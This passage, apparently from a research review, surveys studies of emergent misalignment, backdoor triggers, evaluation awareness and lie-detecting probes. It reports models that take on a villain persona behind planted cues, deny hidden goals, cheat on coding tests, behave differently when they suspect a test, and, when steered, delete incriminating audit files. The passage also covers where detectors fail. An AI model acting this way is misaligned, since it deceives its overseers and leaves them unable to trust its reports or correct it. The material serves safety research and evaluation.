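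Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Steering shows that an existing direction is enough to produce misalignment. But OpenAI trained its SAE without data from the fine-tuned models, so the SAE would have missed any entirely new direction. The same limitation applies to the planted goal of pleasing reward models.

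The toxic persona feature also became more active in some models that scored 0% for misalignment, so it can serve as an early warning. This happened when only 5% of the training examples were malicious. It also happened in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. That model was more deceptive in other tests. A feature found in one kind of misaligned model can therefore help reveal another kind. However, these warnings come from comparing a model's average activations with those of a reference model, which is easier than deciding whether a particular reply is misaligned.

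### Whether different training data lead to one direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues took the difference between a misaligned model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, ablating this direction from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. Directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

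Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. The usual datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice all consist of people asking for advice and receiving it. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on other formats, the agreement often disappeared:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
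|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

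Low plain cosines between misalignment directions can mislead, but an intervention also suggested that the directions differ. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Ablating a random direction would help show how much of this increase comes from general disturbance. The OpenAI results are also consistent with different directions, since the code model had the most distinctive set of active features. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise found low cosines between misalignment directions from different subjects.

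Models trained on similar data may share more than a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the medical, financial and sports datasets. They patched one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far it moved the activation toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models, out of 368 candidates. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

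| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another preserved, on average, between 59% and 119% of their effect on which answer the model preferred. This is good causal evidence that the models share components, though it comes from only nine prompts. All three datasets consist of advice, so the experiment did not test the gap between advice and code.

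Emergent misalignment may also depend on weights shared across subjects. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights identified in one subject reduced emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on another.

### Persona, tone or harm

Two models can both give harmful answers through different mechanisms. A direction computed from harmful and harmless answers may represent harm or tone in general, so finding it in both models would be weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may also encode the content or style of the answers.

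In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B twice before any fine-tuning, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same, the difference in activations reflects how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four subjects, and the resulting subspaces overlapped far more than random ones. About 82% of their common core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

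Nadaf then removed this persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate test, Nadaf added it to the original model:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |

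Adding the subspace doesn't answer the objection, since adding a general axis of harm would probably make any model more harmful. Removing it is more informative, because the model could still have become misaligned by another route during training but did not. The result also held after Nadaf excluded the part of the subspace along the assistant axis.

However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, although the score came from the same alignment ratings and so isn't independent evidence. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still portray a villain on request. The subspace may be necessary for harmful advice of any kind, which would be consistent with the objection. Removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so other mechanisms may also produce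 the behavior once the model has learned it.

These tests make it likely that fine-tuning on bad advice depends on directions the model already had, but they do not show whether those directions represent a character or harmfulness in general. The results for insecure code count against both a single universal persona and a single universal axis of harm. A detector could still use either kind of direction, but it would have to distinguish a misaligned assistant from an assistant writing dialogue for a villain, since the toxic persona feature also activates strongly on such dialogue.

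### Personas behind a planted cue

Fine-tuning can make a model adopt a persona only when a planted cue is present. To study inductive backdoors, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 examples included an unusual formatting instruction, which was absent from the 3,000 ordinary examples in the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained such models and asked for their names. With the instruction, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They behaved normally without it.

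Fine-tuning taught the model to connect this format with this character, but the model must have learned most of the persona earlier, because 90 biographical details can't supply the rest of Hitler's views. This is an inference from behavior, and the researchers did not examine activations. Much of the evidence from reasoning models is also behavioral. Chua and colleagues (2025) found that emergent misalignment occurs in these models too, and that their written reasoning sometimes reveals it.

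Su and colleagues compared activations with and without a cue. They trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a cue, such as "SUDO", and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. Activations moved sharply along the evil persona vector when the cue was present and stayed near normal without it. But they averaged activations over the model's replies, so the shift may reflect malicious text that the model had already written. They describe their evidence as correlational.

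Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. This instruction resembled the coding examples and acted as a trigger.

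Even ordinary emergent misalignment depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test prompt and the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less malicious at greater distances, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They argue that this distinguishes emergent misalignment from a general evil persona, because models told to be evil had an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation for models told to be evil varied widely. In Olmo, it was about −0.65, whether the model was fine-tuned or told to be evil.

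Similarity in a model's hidden states also helps predict which other prompts will work as cues. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on bad advice with a system prompt instructing them to be evil. This technique, inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the bad behavior from spreading to other contexts. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

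The researchers then tried many other system prompts and recorded the model's activation just before each reply. Prompts that produced activations closer to those from training brought back more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. Since the model had not yet written anything, its own malicious text can't explain the result. The recognition stage evidently responds to a range of similar internal states, not just exact words, although the study did not test whether changing those states changes the behavior.

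Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closest to separating the cue from the persona. They fine-tuned models under different system prompts to have habits such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. Some habits stayed tied to the training prompt, while others spread to all prompts. The researchers then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same input and copied activations from the original into the fine-tuned one at selected positions.

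When a habit was tied to one prompt, restoring the activations at the system prompt removed more of it. When a habit had spread, the important positions were the tokens that introduce every assistant reply. The restored activations came from the original model run on the same system prompt, so they still encoded its words and lacked only the changes fine-tuning had made to how the model represents them. This suggests that training a conditional habit changes how the model recognizes the cue, while training a general one changes something closer to the default persona.

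The experiment didn't test whether a cue activates a persona the model already had. To test this, researchers could extract Nadaf's subspace from a model, then plant a cue for a malicious persona and remove the subspace only when the cue is present. If the malicious behavior stopped while a probe could still detect the cue, the model would have learned to recognize the cue and linked it to a persona it already had.

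## Behavior that depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested

In the persona experiments, researchers taught models to respond to a new cue, and it was unclear whether the persona behind the response already existed. A planted behavior can also combine a new response with a condition that the model already represents, such as "this is a test". Language models often recognize when they are being evaluated (evaluation awareness), and some behave differently when they do. In the sleeper agents, a date stood in for the difference between testing and deployment, but an evaluation-aware model responds to its own judgment of whether it is being tested. If planted and natural behaviors both depend on that judgment, steering against the model's internal representation of it should affect both.

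### A planted habit tied to being tested

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The model also learned to treat any interaction with a fictional company as an evaluation. According to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), steering the model toward deployment made type hints less common.

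Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model that must recognize evaluations without a planted cue like the company's name. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about fictional "X100" models, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. A second round of training taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop reasoning aloud about tests. This round used benchmark questions that the model had answered with the symbol and real chatbot conversations in which it had left the symbol out. That training may have tied the symbol more closely to the format of benchmark questions.

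The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100. The last two columns give the results of steering.

| Prompts | No other instruction | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered toward evaluation | Steered toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
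| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

One sentence in the system prompt can nearly eliminate the symbol on knowledge questions or make it appear on most harmful requests. The model therefore learned a rule about evaluations and not just a list of question formats.

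Without such a sentence, the symbol follows only one kind of evaluation awareness. It tended to appear on prompts that the original Qwen model had described as test-like in its reasoning (rank correlation 0.42). It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was testing it (−0.09). The planted habit responds mainly to prompts that resemble exam questions, which a model can recognize without suspecting that the user is testing it.

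### A vector from before the training

To test whether the habit uses a representation that existed before it, Donnelly and colleagues computed steering vectors in the original Qwen model. The most effective one came from 16 pairs of sentences written by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". At each layer, they took the difference in means, evaluation minus deployment, and scaled it to a unit vector v̂. They then steered the fine-tuned model toward deployment by changing its activations h to

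h′ = h − 0.12 m v̂,

where m is the median length of the residual stream vector at that layer. They did this at six layers, from layer 20 to layer 40 of the model's 64.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the symbol's frequency fell from 98.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. A slightly stronger push lowered the frequency to 40.0% but reduced accuracy by 4 points.

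The original model had never learned to connect § with evaluations, so there is no reason to expect a vector taken from it to encode that connection. The vector presumably acts earlier, on the recognition of a test or on the signal that carries this recognition forward. This is good evidence that a representation already in the original model can control a behavior planted later.

The steering tables include no results for random directions, so some of the drop may come from general disturbance to the model. Disturbance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because accuracy held up and steering toward evaluation made the symbol eight times as common on HarmBench. Disturbance might make a model use the symbol less, but would be unlikely to make it use the symbol more.

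The effect was much weaker on some other benchmarks. On MMLU, steering toward deployment lowered the frequency only to 90.6%, whereas telling the model that it was not in an evaluation lowered it to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues used StrategyQA both to train the model and to choose the steering layers and strength, so the drop to 46.6% may be unusually large. The vector may also capture only part of what the sentence in the prompt conveys.

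### Steering without detection

The same vector is a poor detector. When Donnelly and colleagues used it to predict the symbol from the activation just before the model begins to reason, its AUROC was 47.7% on WildChat and between 44% and 50% on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness. It reached 93.1% on BBH, but there the first word of the prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 97.3%.

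Probes trained on the original model's own remarks about being tested did somewhat better. The best had a median AUROC of 66.1% across the four sets. That is still within the range of scores for 12 directions chosen to be neutral, which had a 95th percentile of 69.2% at the same position.

Here a direction controls the behavior without detecting when it will occur, the reverse of some features in the Gaperon models, which detected the planted trigger without controlling the language switch. The sentence pairs state whether the model is being tested, but with ordinary prompts the model must infer this from format and content. Steering may therefore imitate an explicit statement, and the model may normally use other directions to recognize a test. The experiment shows that the existing representation can switch the planted habit on or off, but not that it normally does so.

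### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acquired its evaluation awareness during normal training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report on the model's safety testing, describes experiments with 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting audit records that incriminate it. The model never misbehaved in these experiments, and it usually remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

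Anthropic compared the final model with an earlier snapshot and identified four SAE features that had become more active on tests for misalignment. One of these features responds to fake or suspicious content. The researchers steered against these four features, along with six other SAE features related to ideas such as fiction and simulation, and four vectors derived from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasts an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with an AI having a conversation with a user.

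Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also caused misaligned actions, though most caused them on at most 5% of the honeypots. The table gives the highest rates from any vector on three tests:

| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate after steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
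| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the selected features, caused no misaligned actions on the honeypots and reduced mentions of testing less than the selected features did. This is good evidence that the selected features have a specific effect. The evidence that the prompt-pair vectors have a specific effect is weaker, because Anthropic did not standardize their lengths, so they may have disturbed the model more than the random features did.

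Awareness of being tested apparently isn't the only reason the model behaves well. On the sabotage test, the steered model still behaved far better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The honeypot comparison is less informative, since 9% and 11% differ by only two prompts in 100. The earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness.

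In one honeypot, a company's compliance scan was about to reveal that the model had shared confidential material with students. The unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When steered against the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model deleted them. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behavior without appearing in the response. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether to do so, which is unusual for it, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

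The vectors might also combine evaluation awareness with ethical restraint. Anthropic considers this less likely because the sentence pairs do not mention good or bad behavior and the features do not appear to represent ethics. In longer simulated conversations, steering against several of the vectors made the model more willing to comply with harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. The strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features.

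### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6* reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. It also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. In that case, steering against the representation would remove a precaution the model also uses with real users, so the results would overstate how much worse it behaves outside tests. The suspicious-content feature in Sonnet 4.5 can be interpreted the same way.

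It is also unclear how much awareness the steering removes. Mowshowitz reports that it made Opus 4.6 mention testing less often but had less effect on awareness that the model did not express. How often a model mentions testing is a poor measure of its awareness. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations when asked afterward but mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%.

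Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, steering again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The summary also reports that awareness and misaligned behavior generally rose together across six steering conditions. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, tended to show more concerning behavior in simulated conversations when it mentioned testing less often. The two studies may have measured awareness differently, but other work also suggests that its effect varies. Donnelly and colleagues cite Abdelnabi and Salem's study of reasoning models, in which steering test awareness changed safety-related behavior by different amounts and in different directions.

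Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence connects evaluation awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum post objects that the card gives little information about whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an intervention that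 changes the choice.

### Whether the same vectors work on both

The same kind of vector affects both planted and natural behavior. Donnelly and colleagues computed a vector from the original Qwen model, using the sentence pair that Anthropic had used for its testing-versus-conversation vector. This vector lowered the frequency of the planted symbol on StrategyQA from 98.2% to 84.0%. Neither study compared its vectors with random directions known to have the same strength, and no one has tested this kind of vector on a planted and a natural behavior in the same network.

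In both cases, the representations were also more useful for changing behavior than for predicting it. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 snapshot and used the activity of its four features to classify them as aligned or misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features separated the two classes only weakly, and the separation was even weaker when the researchers used only activations on the prompt. A detector based on such vectors could therefore miss both kinds of behavior, even if steering with them works.

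The two models may still differ in how they recognize a test. The planted symbol appears mainly on exam-like questions, while Claude's honeypots are simulated workplaces with an opportunity to do wrong. On Agentic Misalignment, a benchmark with similar workplace scenarios, the planted model almost never used the symbol, even when told it was being evaluated (0.4%). Its training included no such scenarios, so the planted behavior is largely absent from the setting where researchers have studied the natural behavior most closely.

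Open-weight models could help, but results for one model may not hold for another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Olmo3-32B Think, a learned probe performed much like a random direction at the end of the prompt.

When a developer releases neither weights nor activations, outsiders can only change the prompt and observe the model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a test environment where Claude models tend to cheat. Adding a sentence that identified the environment as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This result, which the forum post calls tentative, suggests that Fable 5.2 responds more strongly to being told about a test. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same representation when it infers on its own that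 it is being tested. That matters because, in the planted model, a single sentence controlled the symbol almost completely, yet a vector built from similar sentences could not predict when the symbol would appear.

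## Lie-detecting probes tested on planted goals and on natural lies

The evidence on evaluation awareness came from separate studies of planted and natural behavior, but *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tests one family of probes on both. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, trained the probes on transcripts in which an assistant says something that the transcript itself shows to be false. Without training them on either kind of behavior, they then applied the probes to models with a planted secret goal and to models that repeat Chinese government positions on political questions.

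### Falsehoods visible in the transcript

The probes target knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The transcript establishes the fact, for example through a tool result that the assistant then misreports.
- The model answers differently when the experimenters remove some pressure from the prompt.
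- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

If the transcript contains the evidence, the falsehood is contextual. Otherwise it is introspective, and labeling it requires knowledge of the particular model.

The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Half contain falsehoods, which either depend on context or contradict well-known facts. About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets. The researchers took conversations with an honest or deceptive answer, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, so a probe can't succeed just by recognizing the word. Another 18% come from models that played deception games, were told or pressured to lie, or took on disreputable personas. The remaining 6% cover special cases such as misreported tool results. The researchers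 estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

All four types of probe read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth:

| Probe | What it computes | Parameters for a 27B Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | A linear probe on the last token at each layer, averaged | 31 thousand |
| MLP ensemble | A small neural network on the last token at each layer, averaged | 7.9 million |
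| EFC | Averages and covariances of activations over many tokens, with the layers combined | 4.0 million |
| Axial | A small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers | 7.6 million |

To check an answer, the researchers usually add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves. The contrast score is

c(x) = s(x, "Yes") − s(x, "No"),

where s is the probe's score for the conversation x with that reply. After a lie, "Yes" is false and "No" is true, so c should be high. After an honest answer, it should be low. The subtraction removes anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally. The 2024 defection probes also used the difference between a yes and a no, but only once, to define a direction.

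### One denial, true for one model and false for another

The planted goals are in eight fine-tuned variants of Qwen3.6-27B. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one variant to promote Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, when the system prompt gives the user's account tier as "enterprise". It denies having this goal. When the tier is "free", it behaves like the original model. On new questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise users 158 times out of 159 and never to free users.

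The other seven variants come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Each has a hidden habit, such as inventing citations about AI safety or assuming the user is a woman, and denies it when asked.

Two variants can give the same denial when asked about a goal that only one of them has. If their written reasoning is removed, a monitor that reads only the text cannot distinguish the lie from the honest denial. The axial probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

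But those two variants have different weights, and fine-tuning could have raised all of one variant's scores. Comparisons within one network avoid this problem. With enterprise users, the Bird Labs variant is lying when it denies its own goal and honest when it denies the other variants' goals. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.7%, again catching 94% of the lies, with a 2% false-alarm rate. Every prompt in that test had the enterprise label, so the label alone can't explain the result.

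When the researchers changed the tier to "free", the probe flagged only 2% of the denials about Bird Labs. A high score therefore requires both the enterprise label and a question about the goal, which together make the denial false. The AUROC for free users was still 75%, so asking about the planted goal seems to raise the score somewhat even when the denial is true.

### Results for all eight planted goals

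The table gives the axial probe's results for each variant, and each variant has its own probe. "Self-report", which uses no probe, is the model's log probability of "No" minus its log probability of "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. In the last column, the conversation begins with an example of the hidden habit.

| Planted goal or habit | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | Self-report AUROC | AUROC after an example |
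|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 94% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 91% | 42% | 85% | 99% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 37% | 86% | 99% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 17% | 91% | 96% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 25% | 96% | 88% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 97% | 93% |
| Fails math questions in English | 63% | 5% | 72% | 93% |

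The probes performed best on Bird Labs by a wide margin, with a median AUROC of 91%. But the median share of lies caught was only 40%, and the researchers set each threshold using the honest answers in the test. The linear ensemble had a median AUROC of 90%, so the more complex architecture made little difference. Self-report also had a median of 91%. These models firmly deny their particular goals, but the probabilities they assign to answers to a general question about truthfulness often reveal the lie.

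For the math variant, Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the habit when the conversation contains no example of it. A different tool, which translates activations into answers to questions, also did worst on this variant. They see the probe's improvement to 93% after an example as support. But once the conversation includes a deliberately wrong answer, the denial contradicts the transcript, so the lie becomes partly contextual, which is the kind the probe was trained to detect.

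The planted lies may also be unusually close to the probes' training data, FIBS, which includes many lies told under instruction. These variants learned to imitate a model that had been instructed to pursue the goal and deny it. The citation variant still reasons that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior", although its prompt contains no such instruction. A goal that arose in ordinary training might have no imagined instruction behind it.

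### Why an earlier test failed

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, had found that lie detection was much weaker in the seven variants they built. They were concerned that a model trained to give false answers may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. They reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they appeared to lie about.

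They therefore trained variants whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief before the denial, then tested some of the beliefs on unrelated tasks. For example, they asked a model that secretly assumed the user was a woman to translate an English sentence into French, which required choosing between masculine and feminine forms. The Qwen3.6 gender variants acted on their assumption in 78% of such tests. On 94% of new math questions, the math variant reasoned about underperforming.

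The researchers compared how well lie detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught lies that the prompt instructed or encouraged a model to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
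|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

Some of this failure comes from the thresholds. The probe on the model's answer still ranked trained lies fairly well, but it was nearly useless at the threshold set on ordinary conversations. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

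The "did you lie?" probe worked well, with 85% balanced accuracy, when a prompt rather than fine-tuning gave the model the gender secret. This suggests that fine-tuning caused the later drop. The two other detectors did poorly even with the prompted version.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the earlier "did you lie?" probe on honest answers to control questions and lies about the hidden habits. The median AUROC was 94% for the axial probe and 75% for the earlier probe. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 74% to 86%, depending on the layer, so both the new data and the larger architecture may have helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions differed and the earlier results averaged over two versions of Qwen. The axial probe also had access to the written reasoning, which states the hidden habit. For the math variant, the earlier probe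 was slightly better, at 74% compared with 70%.

### Natural lies about politics

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that planted lies may be a poor substitute for natural ones, because training a model to lie can confine the lying to a small part of the network and make it easy to detect. To study natural lies, they wrote questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately.

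Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 of these questions to five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The prompts are plain questions, so although the abstract describes the models as lying under pressure, any pressure comes from earlier training. A Claude model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for deceptiveness without seeing the written reasoning. The researchers counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest, which made up 81% to 92% of each model's answers.

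| Test | Evidence of belief | Axial AUROC | Linear ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs goal | Training | 99.7% | about 100% |
| Eight planted goals, median | Training and written reasoning | 91% | 90% |
| Political answers, all models except Qwen3.5-2B | Some correct answers | at least 98% | at least 98% |

In the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the four probes scored between 61% and 80%. In the larger Qwen models, the axial probe caught 86% to 100% of deceptive answers with at most 4% false alarms. The researchers had set the probe's threshold in advance using other honest transcripts, so this test is stricter than the one for the planted goals.

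The higher scores don't show that natural lies are easier to detect. Keeping only the extreme answers makes the task easier, and anyone familiar with the history could often label these answers from the text alone. The honest answers also came from as few as two of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so differences in subject could account for some of the separation. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would avoid this. In the one such pair the paper prints, about the 2019 Hong Kong elections, the misleading answer had a higher contrast score than the truthful one, as expected (−4.84 versus −15.93).

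The evidence that these answers are lies is also indirect. The Claude model judged whether an answer denied well-documented events, not whether the model that wrote it believed the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure belief separately on each political question. The main evidence that the models disbelieve their denials is Casademunt and colleagues' finding that censored models sometimes give correct answers. Those models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. They evidently have the correct information, but they may also have learned the official version, and it is unclear which they treat as true while answering.

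Casademunt and colleagues had already found that linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements worked well on two Qwen3 models, so the political result is less likely to depend on something specific to FIBS.

### Natural lies with a measured belief

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues did measure belief question by question. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model chose the same letter every time. They told the model that the answer key gave a particular letter. This hint agreed with the model's belief in one version and led it to choose a different letter in the other. They kept only the answers that didn't mention the key. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and filled in "Yes" as its reply.

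Nobody had planted this habit, which resembles sycophancy except that the model defers to an answer key instead of a user's opinion. The axial probe ranked the two kinds of reply almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. With thresholds set in advance, it caught 53% to 97% of the lies in all but the two weakest models, with false alarm rates of 0% to 7%. Without the written reasoning, the linear and MLP ensembles caught at most 42% of the lies in any model. A single token therefore gave less usable information here than for the political answers.

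The honest and deceptive replies concern the same questions, so this test controls for subject. But a model that knows the material usually believes the correct answer, so the deceptive replies mostly follow incorrect answers. The probe may partly detect the incorrect answer rather than the false statement about the key.

### What transfer does and doesn't cover

Planted and natural lies plausibly share some representation of knowingly saying something false. Probes trained on the same dataset detect both, and simple linear probes often do nearly as well as larger ones. But the evidence is indirect, because the planted goals are in Qwen3.6-27B and the political tests used other networks. Each network had its own probes, so no single direction has been shown to detect both kinds of lie. A direct test would be to apply the Bird Labs variant's probe to that same model's political answers.

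Even if planted and natural lies shared a representation of falsehood, it would reveal little about what triggers them. The Bird Labs variant has to recognize an account tier, and a censored model a political subject. The probes usually read a reply added after the answer, when the model has already recognized the condition and responded to it. By contrast, the political directions in the censorship experiments separate sensitive subjects from ordinary ones whether or not the answer is false.

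An auditor would therefore still need to find the condition. An auditor who poses as a free user and asks the Bird Labs variant about its goal learns almost nothing. The questions must also be specific enough to produce a lie. The researchers removed general ones such as "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" because a denial would be false for every variant. Removing them was necessary for clean labels, but it leaves open how well the probes work when an auditor has no idea what the goal is. The probes also can't detect a planted behavior that involves no false statement, such as a switch from English to French.

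### Models that believe they are right

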